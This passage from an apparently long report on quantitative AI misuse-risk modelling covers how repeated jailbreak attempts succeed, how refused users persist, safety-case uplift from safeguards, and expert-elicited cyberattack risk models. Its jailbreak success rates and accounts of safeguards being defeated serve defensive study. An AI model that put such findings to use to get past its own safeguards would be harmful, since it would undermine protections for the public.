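The expected number of successes in 100 attempts is 9.1 in both columns. But when all 100 attempts are on a single target, there is a 26% chance that none succeed, and otherwise an average of about 12 do. The variance of the number of successes is 19 times what it would be with a new target for each attempt.

The next table applies these numbers to 10,000 attempts by groups of different sizes. Each person picks one target at random and keeps trying, even after a success.

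| People | Attempts each | Expected harmful responses | People with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 909 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 909 | 407 |
| 100 | 100 | 909 | 74 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 909 | 9 |

The number of risky requests and the average failure probability are the same in every row, but the number of people who get what they want differs by a factor of 100. If a misuser needs only one good answer and gains nothing from repeats, the event rate depends on the last column. To keep using V × b × f × h, an analyst would need an h about 100 times lower for the bottom row than for the top one.

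When people already make many attempts each, the number who succeed depends more on how many people try than on how often each one tries. Doubling the number of people who make 100 attempts each doubles the number who succeed, but doubling each person's attempts to 200 raises it by only about 9%. This doesn't hold for someone who needs many different answers, such as a fraudster who writes a new message for every victim.

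Feng and colleagues checked the approach on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler forecast, which counts a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that will never succeed, was off by 12 points. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge.

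A failure probability measured from single attempts can also mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded on about 27% of first attempts and another on about 15%, according to the fitted curves. By 15 attempts the second method had overtaken the first, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the first. If real attackers are persistent, a developer who measured only first attempts would defend against the wrong method.

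Some targets may never fail, for example because a filter blocks every answer on the topic. Feng and colleagues allow for this in their appendix by giving a fraction of the targets a success probability of zero. If that fraction were 20%, then 100 attempts would succeed 59% of the time instead of 73.6%, and no number of attempts would raise the figure above 80%.

### Harmful requests in a stream of harmless ones

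A real service receives harmful requests mixed with many harmless ones. Feng and colleagues extend their model to a stream of N prompts in which a fraction q is harmful, assuming that harmless prompts never produce a harmful answer. They consider two cases, one in which a single person keeps attacking the same target and one in which each harmful prompt has an independent target.

For the single target, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on N × q, the expected number of harmful prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is harmful, a stream of 100,000 contains about 100 attempts, and the chance is about 74%, as before, because the other 99,900 or so harmless prompts don't affect it.

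For independent targets, the printed formula is 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, where m is the average success probability, α/(α + β). This leaves out q, so it is right only if every prompt is harmful. With harmless prompts included, each prompt succeeds with probability q × m, and the chance should be

1 − (1 − q × m)ᴺ

The omission makes little difference in the stream of 100,000 prompts, where both versions give a chance above 99.9%. But in a stream of 1,000 prompts with one expected attack, the printed formula gives practically 100%, while the corrected formula gives 8.7%.

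Independent targets are probably the better approximation for a large service's total traffic, because many people pursue different aims. The single-target formula suits a specific threat, such as one group seeking one set of dangerous instructions.

### Events that come in bursts

Concentrated misuse also changes how harmful events are spread over time. A person who finds a wording that works can use it repeatedly, and others can copy it, as they did with the jailbreak prompts in WildChat. A single answer can lead to several events. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven posts with one prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account.

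Statisticians call the result *overdispersion*, meaning that event counts vary more than they would if events were independent and occurred at a constant rate. Suppose the chat service's harmful events always come in bursts of ten, with the same long-run average.

| | Independent events | Bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events a year | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Chance of a year without events | 69% | 96% |
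| Chance of ten or more events in a year | less than 1 in 100 billion | 3.6% |
| Average time between events or bursts | 1,000 days | 10,000 days |
| 95% upper bound on the yearly rate after one year without events | 3 events | 30 events |

If events come in bursts, the chance of a quiet year is exp(−0.0365), or about 96%, because bursts are ten times rarer than single events. A company would then usually have a clean record for decades, so a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety. The upper bound in the last row is 30 events a year, because the rule of three gives at most three bursts a year, of ten events each.

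Bursts usually vary in size. If 99% of bursts contain one event and 1% contain 100, the average burst has about two events and the chance of a quiet year is 83%. But the variance of the yearly count is 51 times the mean, compared with ten times when every burst contains ten events. The chance of a quiet year depends on the average burst size, while the variance depends mostly on the rare large bursts, which an analyst is least likely to have seen.

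To check for overdispersion, the analyst can compare the variance of monthly counts with their mean, which are equal in the Poisson model. Suppose a service has 12 incidents in a year, with five in March, one in July and six in September. The mean is 1 a month and the variance is 4.5, far more than chance would plausibly produce. An event expected once in 1,000 days produces too few counts for this test. The analyst can instead check how many harmful responses, which occur ten times a day in the chat service, come from the same accounts or use the same wording.

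An analyst who counts each address as one person during a traffic spike could also badly misjudge η. The later part of the larger WildChat collection has sudden jumps in daily conversations and in the number of addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this activity, which it describes as non-conversational.

### What people do after a refusal

The number of attempts depends partly on how the model responds. After a refusal, a user may give up, try again or go to another service. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each refused user tries again with probability c. People stop once they succeed. The chance that a person eventually succeeds is

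p / (1 − c × (1 − p))

| Chance of trying again, c | People who succeed, p = 1% | People who succeed, p = 0.5% | Average attempts, p = 1% | Average attempts, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 50% | 33% | 50 | 67 |

If nobody tries again, halving the failure probability halves the number of people who succeed. If 99% try again after each refusal, the same change reduces that number by only a third, because people partly offset the extra refusals by making more attempts. Those attempts raise the number of risky requests by a third. A developer who saw b rise after a safety improvement might wrongly conclude that more people were attempting misuse.

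This is another reason not to treat b and f as independent inputs. The simple formula also overstates how often persistent users succeed, because it gives every attempt the same chance. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues allows for hard targets. No public dataset seems to give a value of c for serious misuse.

In one case from OpenAI's report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign probably used Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's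 PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

ChatGPT's logs would record the October request as a risky request without a failure. That is correct for estimating harm caused by ChatGPT, but the refusal didn't prevent the campaign. It may have made the campaign slower or worse. The posts that OpenAI found had little reach, and the most-viewed of the campaign's images on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. But the user claimed in their own report that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so we can't attribute the low reach to the refusal alone.

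The case also shows how counting accounts can hide the scale of an operation. OpenAI banned one account, but the user's reports described a wider effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. In η, that organisation counts the same as a curious teenager with one account, which is one reason full risk models estimate the number and resources of different kinds of actors separately.

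OpenAI only found out that the campaign had continued because the user came back. In a company's logs, a refused user who moves to another model and never returns looks the same as one who gave up. Suppose a new safeguard stops 100 people a year from getting a harmful answer from the company's model. If 40 of them go elsewhere and half of those succeed, the safeguard prevents 80 successes, but the company would count 100 from its logs.

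## Risk models that follow a request through to real harm

A company's logs end with the model's answer. They don't show what the user does with it, often in secret and weeks later, so the harm probability h is usually the least observed input in V × b × f × h. Victims may not notice an attack, or may not know that the attacker used AI. The most serious harms have hardly ever happened, so there are almost no cases to count.

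In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say that the shortage of data on real harm from AI makes risk models hard to check. They mention one exception, which is that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common such attacks can be. The limit is loose, however, because by the rule of three even 30 years without an attack would be compatible with one attack every ten years.

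Analysts therefore split h into smaller steps, measure the ones they can and ask experts about the rest. They have no standard way to split it. A scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues, which the methodology paper reviews, multiplies the probabilities that an AI system has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. Other models are built around the time an attacker needs, the stages of an attack or the route to a lawsuit.

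### Measuring misuse in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, by showing that the safeguards keep the added risk below some threshold. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

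The model treats everything as a matter of time. The assistant saves a novice time, and the safeguards cost time. It needs these inputs:

- a, the number of attempts a year
- D, the expected damage from one success
- g(t), the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend
- p(t), the chance of success for someone who spends time t, with separate curves for no assistant, an unprotected assistant and a protected one.

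The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) g(t) dt

where the integral is the average chance of success among everyone who tries. The *uplift* is the damage that the assistant adds:

U = R(protected assistant) − R(no assistant)

The published equation for R without an assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the uplift would then be zero or negative no matter how dangerous the assistant was.

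Experts estimate a, D, g and the success curve without an assistant. Tests of the model's abilities help them to estimate the curve for the unprotected version. To get the third curve, the developer pays a team of testers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards, and records how long this takes. If a user of the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days, so the user reaches the same chance of success later:

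p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The developer can test some safeguards separately. For example, a second team can measure how long it takes to recover from an account ban, and the developer can then add that time to the main results.

### Varying two inputs

Clymer and colleagues put their example values on an interactive website rather than in the paper. The values here are invented. Suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt, each spends four months on it on average, and one success causes $1 billion of damage. Each month of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.1 points with an unprotected assistant. A user makes one useful request a day with the unprotected assistant. Getting past safeguards adds four days per request, so progress is five times slower.

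| | Average chance of success | Successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.04% | 0.02 | $20 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.4% | 0.2 | $200 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.08% | 0.04 | $40 million |

The uplift is $20 million a year. Half of the expected successes would have happened without the assistant, so counting every success by someone who used it would double the estimate of the harm it caused.

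The next table shows how the uplift changes with the number of attempts and the time lost to safeguards.

| Attempts a year | 2 days lost per request | 4 days | 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $23 million | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| 50 | $47 million | $20 million | $2.2 million |
| 100 | $93 million | $40 million | $4.4 million |

The uplift is the damage with the assistant minus the damage without it. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift, as it would if the model only multiplied its inputs. Doubling the time lost from four days to eight cuts the uplift by a factor of nine, because the damage with the assistant falls almost to the level without it. At four days, a 1% increase in the number of attempts raises the uplift by 1%, while a 1% increase in the time lost lowers it by about 1.6%.

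The time lost therefore affects the estimate more, but the developer can measure it. If the testers' figure is right to within a factor of two, the uplift lies between $2.2 million and $47 million. If the experts could be wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the range is $2 million to $200 million, and the damage per success may be just as uncertain. So a and D probably account for most of the uncertainty. This is an inference from the model's structure, since Clymer and colleagues report no sensitivity test.

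The example also shows that h can't be treated as a constant. With the safeguards, each novice gets about 24 answers in four months, or 1,200 a year for all 50. They add 0.02 successes a year, so h is 1 in 60,000 per answer. Without the safeguards, the novices get 6,000 answers a year and add 0.18 successes, so h is 1 in 33,000. An analyst who measured h with the safeguards in place and kept it fixed would underestimate the effect of losing them.

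All of this assumes that the chance of success rises in a straight line, so only the average time matters. If success required at least six months' worth of progress, the safeguards would stretch that to 30 months, and anyone unwilling to work that long would have no chance.

### Six assumptions about the novices

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false. They say a developer can still make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

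- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

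The independence assumption matters least here because it doesn't affect the expected damage. Assuming a fixed number of attempts is more serious, because an assistant that makes success more likely may also attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If it raised the number of attempts in the example from 50 to 60, the damage with the assistant would be $48 million, while the damage without it would stay at $20 million. The uplift would then be $28 million instead of $20 million. A developer who tried to be conservative by using 60 attempts in both scenarios would estimate the uplift at only $24 million.

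The assumption about identical requests fails when the safeguards are very good. If each request took more than nine extra days, the formula would give a negative uplift, as if people kept using an assistant that slowed them down. They would actually stop using it, so the uplift shouldn't fall below zero.

The model can also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards. In the published simulation, a method that defeats all of them becomes available, and the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the method. The developer has promised to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. But the three-month delay depends on the example values, and the simulation assumes that the new method doesn't change the rate of attempts. A widely shared method could well attract new users, since hundreds of people copied the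 same jailbreak prompts in the public WildChat logs.

The delay also exists only for harms that take a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. They also call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters."

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

For cyberattacks, analysts have more past events to draw on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model calculates the expected damage per year as

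attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they got past the safeguards or because they use a modified open model. The calculations therefore leave out the failure probability f, so the results don't show how much a company's safeguards help.

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. Each step's probability applies only to attackers who have completed the previous step. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a small change to each one can greatly change the result. If an attack had ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack would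 succeed 11% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 90% would raise the overall figure to 35%.

Evidence for these probabilities is thin even for attacks that don't involve AI, because failed attacks usually go unreported and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. The team estimated the baseline without AI from threat reports, case studies and expert reviews.

They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each question they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two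 values. They discussed their answers and then gave a second set.

Each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about the models on the forum LessWrong. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

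A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every input from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, which preserves some of the correlation between inputs. For example, an expert who expects many attackers may also expect large losses, and mixing answers from different experts within a run would obscure that relationship.

The intervals are reliable only if the experts judge their own uncertainty well. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider intervals. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were far from the average but no less sure of themselves. One expert estimated AI-assisted attacks at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

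### Which inputs drive the cyber results

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. It was lower in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms.

The two decreases may be partly an artefact. In its written explanations, the simulated expert said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower and more symmetric intervals than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose mean is

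(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline curve runs from 100 to 1,500 attackers with a mean of 400, and the curve with AI runs from 150 to 250 with a mean of 200. Going by the means, the number of attackers would appear to halve, even though the most likely number is 200 on both curves.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how much each of the four inputs contributed to the change in each scenario. The Shapley effects described earlier divide the variance of a result rather than a change in it. When the result is the product of its inputs, each input's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the total rose. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the probability of success by 50% and the damage by 20%, and left the attempts per attacker unchanged, the total would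 rise 3.6-fold. The number of attackers would account for 54% of this increase, the probability of success for 32% and the damage for 14%.

No single input was the main driver in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The step that contributes most to the increase in the probability of success can also change as AI improves. In the scenario with human experts, most of that increase at the 2025 level of AI capability came from attackers gaining higher access rights inside a network, but at the highest level it was spread more evenly across the steps.

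The team also tested which input contributes most to the uncertainty, using an index that measures how far the distribution of the total shifts once the analyst knows one input. Here too, all four contributed about equally. So no input dominates in the cyber models, and unlike in the safety case, the modellers tested this.

But eight of the nine scenarios rely on a simulated expert, which had trouble with three of the four inputs. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower, and its estimated increase in total damage was in some cases less than a tenth of theirs. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. If human experts had estimated all nine scenarios, the number of attackers and the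 damage per attack might well have dominated.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which estimates they disagree with. The models assume that defences stay the same while attackers' tools improve, and nobody has yet checked the models against records of real incidents.

### From a benchmark score to a lawsuit

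In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most report only how often a model fails. To show what such a rate could mean in practice, they used one to estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims against a company with a chatbot.

The failure rate comes from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. When testers put requests for copyrighted text into known jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 Turbo complied 0.6% of the time. The table shows how to convert this rate into a sum of money.

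| Step | Value | What remains per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million queries | Assumed: 1,000 daily users with ten queries each |
| Jailbreaks that ask for copyrighted text | 1% | 36,500 requests | Stand-in: all jailbreaks found in WildChat |
| Model complies | 0.6% | 219 failures | HarmBench |
| Failure leads to a legal claim | 0.2% | 0.44 claims | Stand-in: US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
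| Loss per claim | $31,591 | $13,800 | 202 US damages awards from 2011 to 2020 |

Yu and colleagues round the values to powers of ten and get about $10,000 a year, which they present as an illustration of the method. The event rate is 0.44 claims a year, so the recurrence interval is 2.3 years.

Two of the steps in the calculation are guesses. No reliable figure exists for the share of jailbreaks that ask for copyrighted text, so the calculation in effect assumes they all do. If only one in 100 did, the cost would fall to $138 a year. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out people who ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

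The legal link, h, is the weakest in this model. Each year, rights holders send websites about two million takedown notices, which ask them to remove material, and file 3,944 copyright lawsuits in US federal courts. Dividing lawsuits by notices gives 0.2%. But rights holders send a notice only after they have found a copy, and most chatbot answers are seen only by the person who asked, so the share of failures that lead to a lawsuit is probably far lower. Many lawsuits also end without an award, whereas the last row of the table includes only cases that had one.

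The loss per claim, by contrast, is too low. The figure of $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary mean. If the awards are log-normal with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the mean is about 13 times higher, roughly $400,000, and the expected cost is about $180,000 a year.

They varied the size of the award and the size of the platform, either of which could raise the result by two or three orders of magnitude, but kept the two stand-ins fixed. Individual awards range from $345 to $2.9 million within two standard deviations of the middle, but the expected cost depends only on the mean award. Under the log-normal assumption, 202 awards are enough to estimate that mean with an uncertainty factor of about 1.6. For a company that knows its own traffic, the two stand-ins are therefore probably the main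 source of uncertainty. This is again an inference, since the paper doesn't test it.

A second example in the same paper assesses chatbots' responses but not the harm that results from them. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, then weighted the shortcomings by severity and by each service's estimated reach. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the "potential-harm burden" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the gap comes from reach, which was 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, a ratio of about 20. Because the burden ratio is smaller than the reach ratio, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score per conversation must have been better.

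The published figures show that usage volume dominates in this comparison. The burden doesn't include a value for h, and the paper says it estimates neither the probability of harm nor the number of people harmed, so the burden can't be converted into a recurrence interval.

### Asking experts for the answer directly

An analyst could ask experts how much total harm they expect instead of estimating each step. In the comments on SaferAI's LessWrong post, a reader named Fabien argued that this would probably give better estimates. Experts who know a model well could estimate its yearly damage using everything they know, much of which benchmark scores leave out. Fabien doubted that these scores are very informative about the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

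The main objection was that the models multiply four separate numbers, a structure that leaves out how attackers, companies and governments react. If an attack becomes very profitable, more people will attempt it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. AI could also help defenders find weaknesses in their own software first. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these reactions.

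The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question improved estimates. They conceded that the studies are old and might not apply to their kind of model, and that the gain might be lost when the narrow answers are multiplied together. They haven't compared the two approaches, mainly because experts' time is expensive.

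If experts can estimate each of four independent inputs with an uncertainty factor of 3, the combined uncertainty factor is 9. Estimating the total directly is then better only if experts can do it with a factor below 9. But this factor covers only errors in the inputs. If the formula leaves out a reaction that could change the damage tenfold, the real uncertainty is much larger, and more precise inputs won't reduce it.

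The modellers agreed that treating the inputs as independent is a limitation. If the number of attacks and the damage per attack rise together, the mean damage is higher than the models estimate, as with b and h in the chat service. Statistical tools can include such correlations, but experts would then have to estimate them too, and the modellers weren't sure that this would improve the result.

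The modellers also found that experts reached a consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien called this a bad reason to prefer such questions, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with how the model combines the steps, and the method hides that disagreement. The modellers answered that experts asked about the total may each be imagining a different attack. Both points seem right. The simulation preserves disagreements about the inputs, since it draws each set of values from one expert, but it applies the same formula to every set. Asking the same experts for a total as well would show whether they accept that formula.

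Splitting up the estimate also shows where the risk comes from. SaferAI gives the example of WASH-1400, a study of nuclear reactor safety that the NRC published in 1975. Its probabilities drew intense criticism, and the NRC rejected part of its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with seemingly minor failures. Fabien thought the comparison with AI was weak, because nuclear risk estimates rely much more on modelling.

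Experts can also estimate the total risk under a stated condition. The methodology paper describes work by Halstead and Righetti, who estimated how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a dangerous pathogen. A laboratory study can test whether the condition holds, while experts judge the steps that no study can observe.

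The modellers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed models. Real losses could eventually show which kind is more accurate, at least for common crimes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from ransomware and yearly losses hardly change, something in it is wrong. But if an attack is expected once in 50 years, a decade without one is the most likely outcome and would be little evidence for or against either method.
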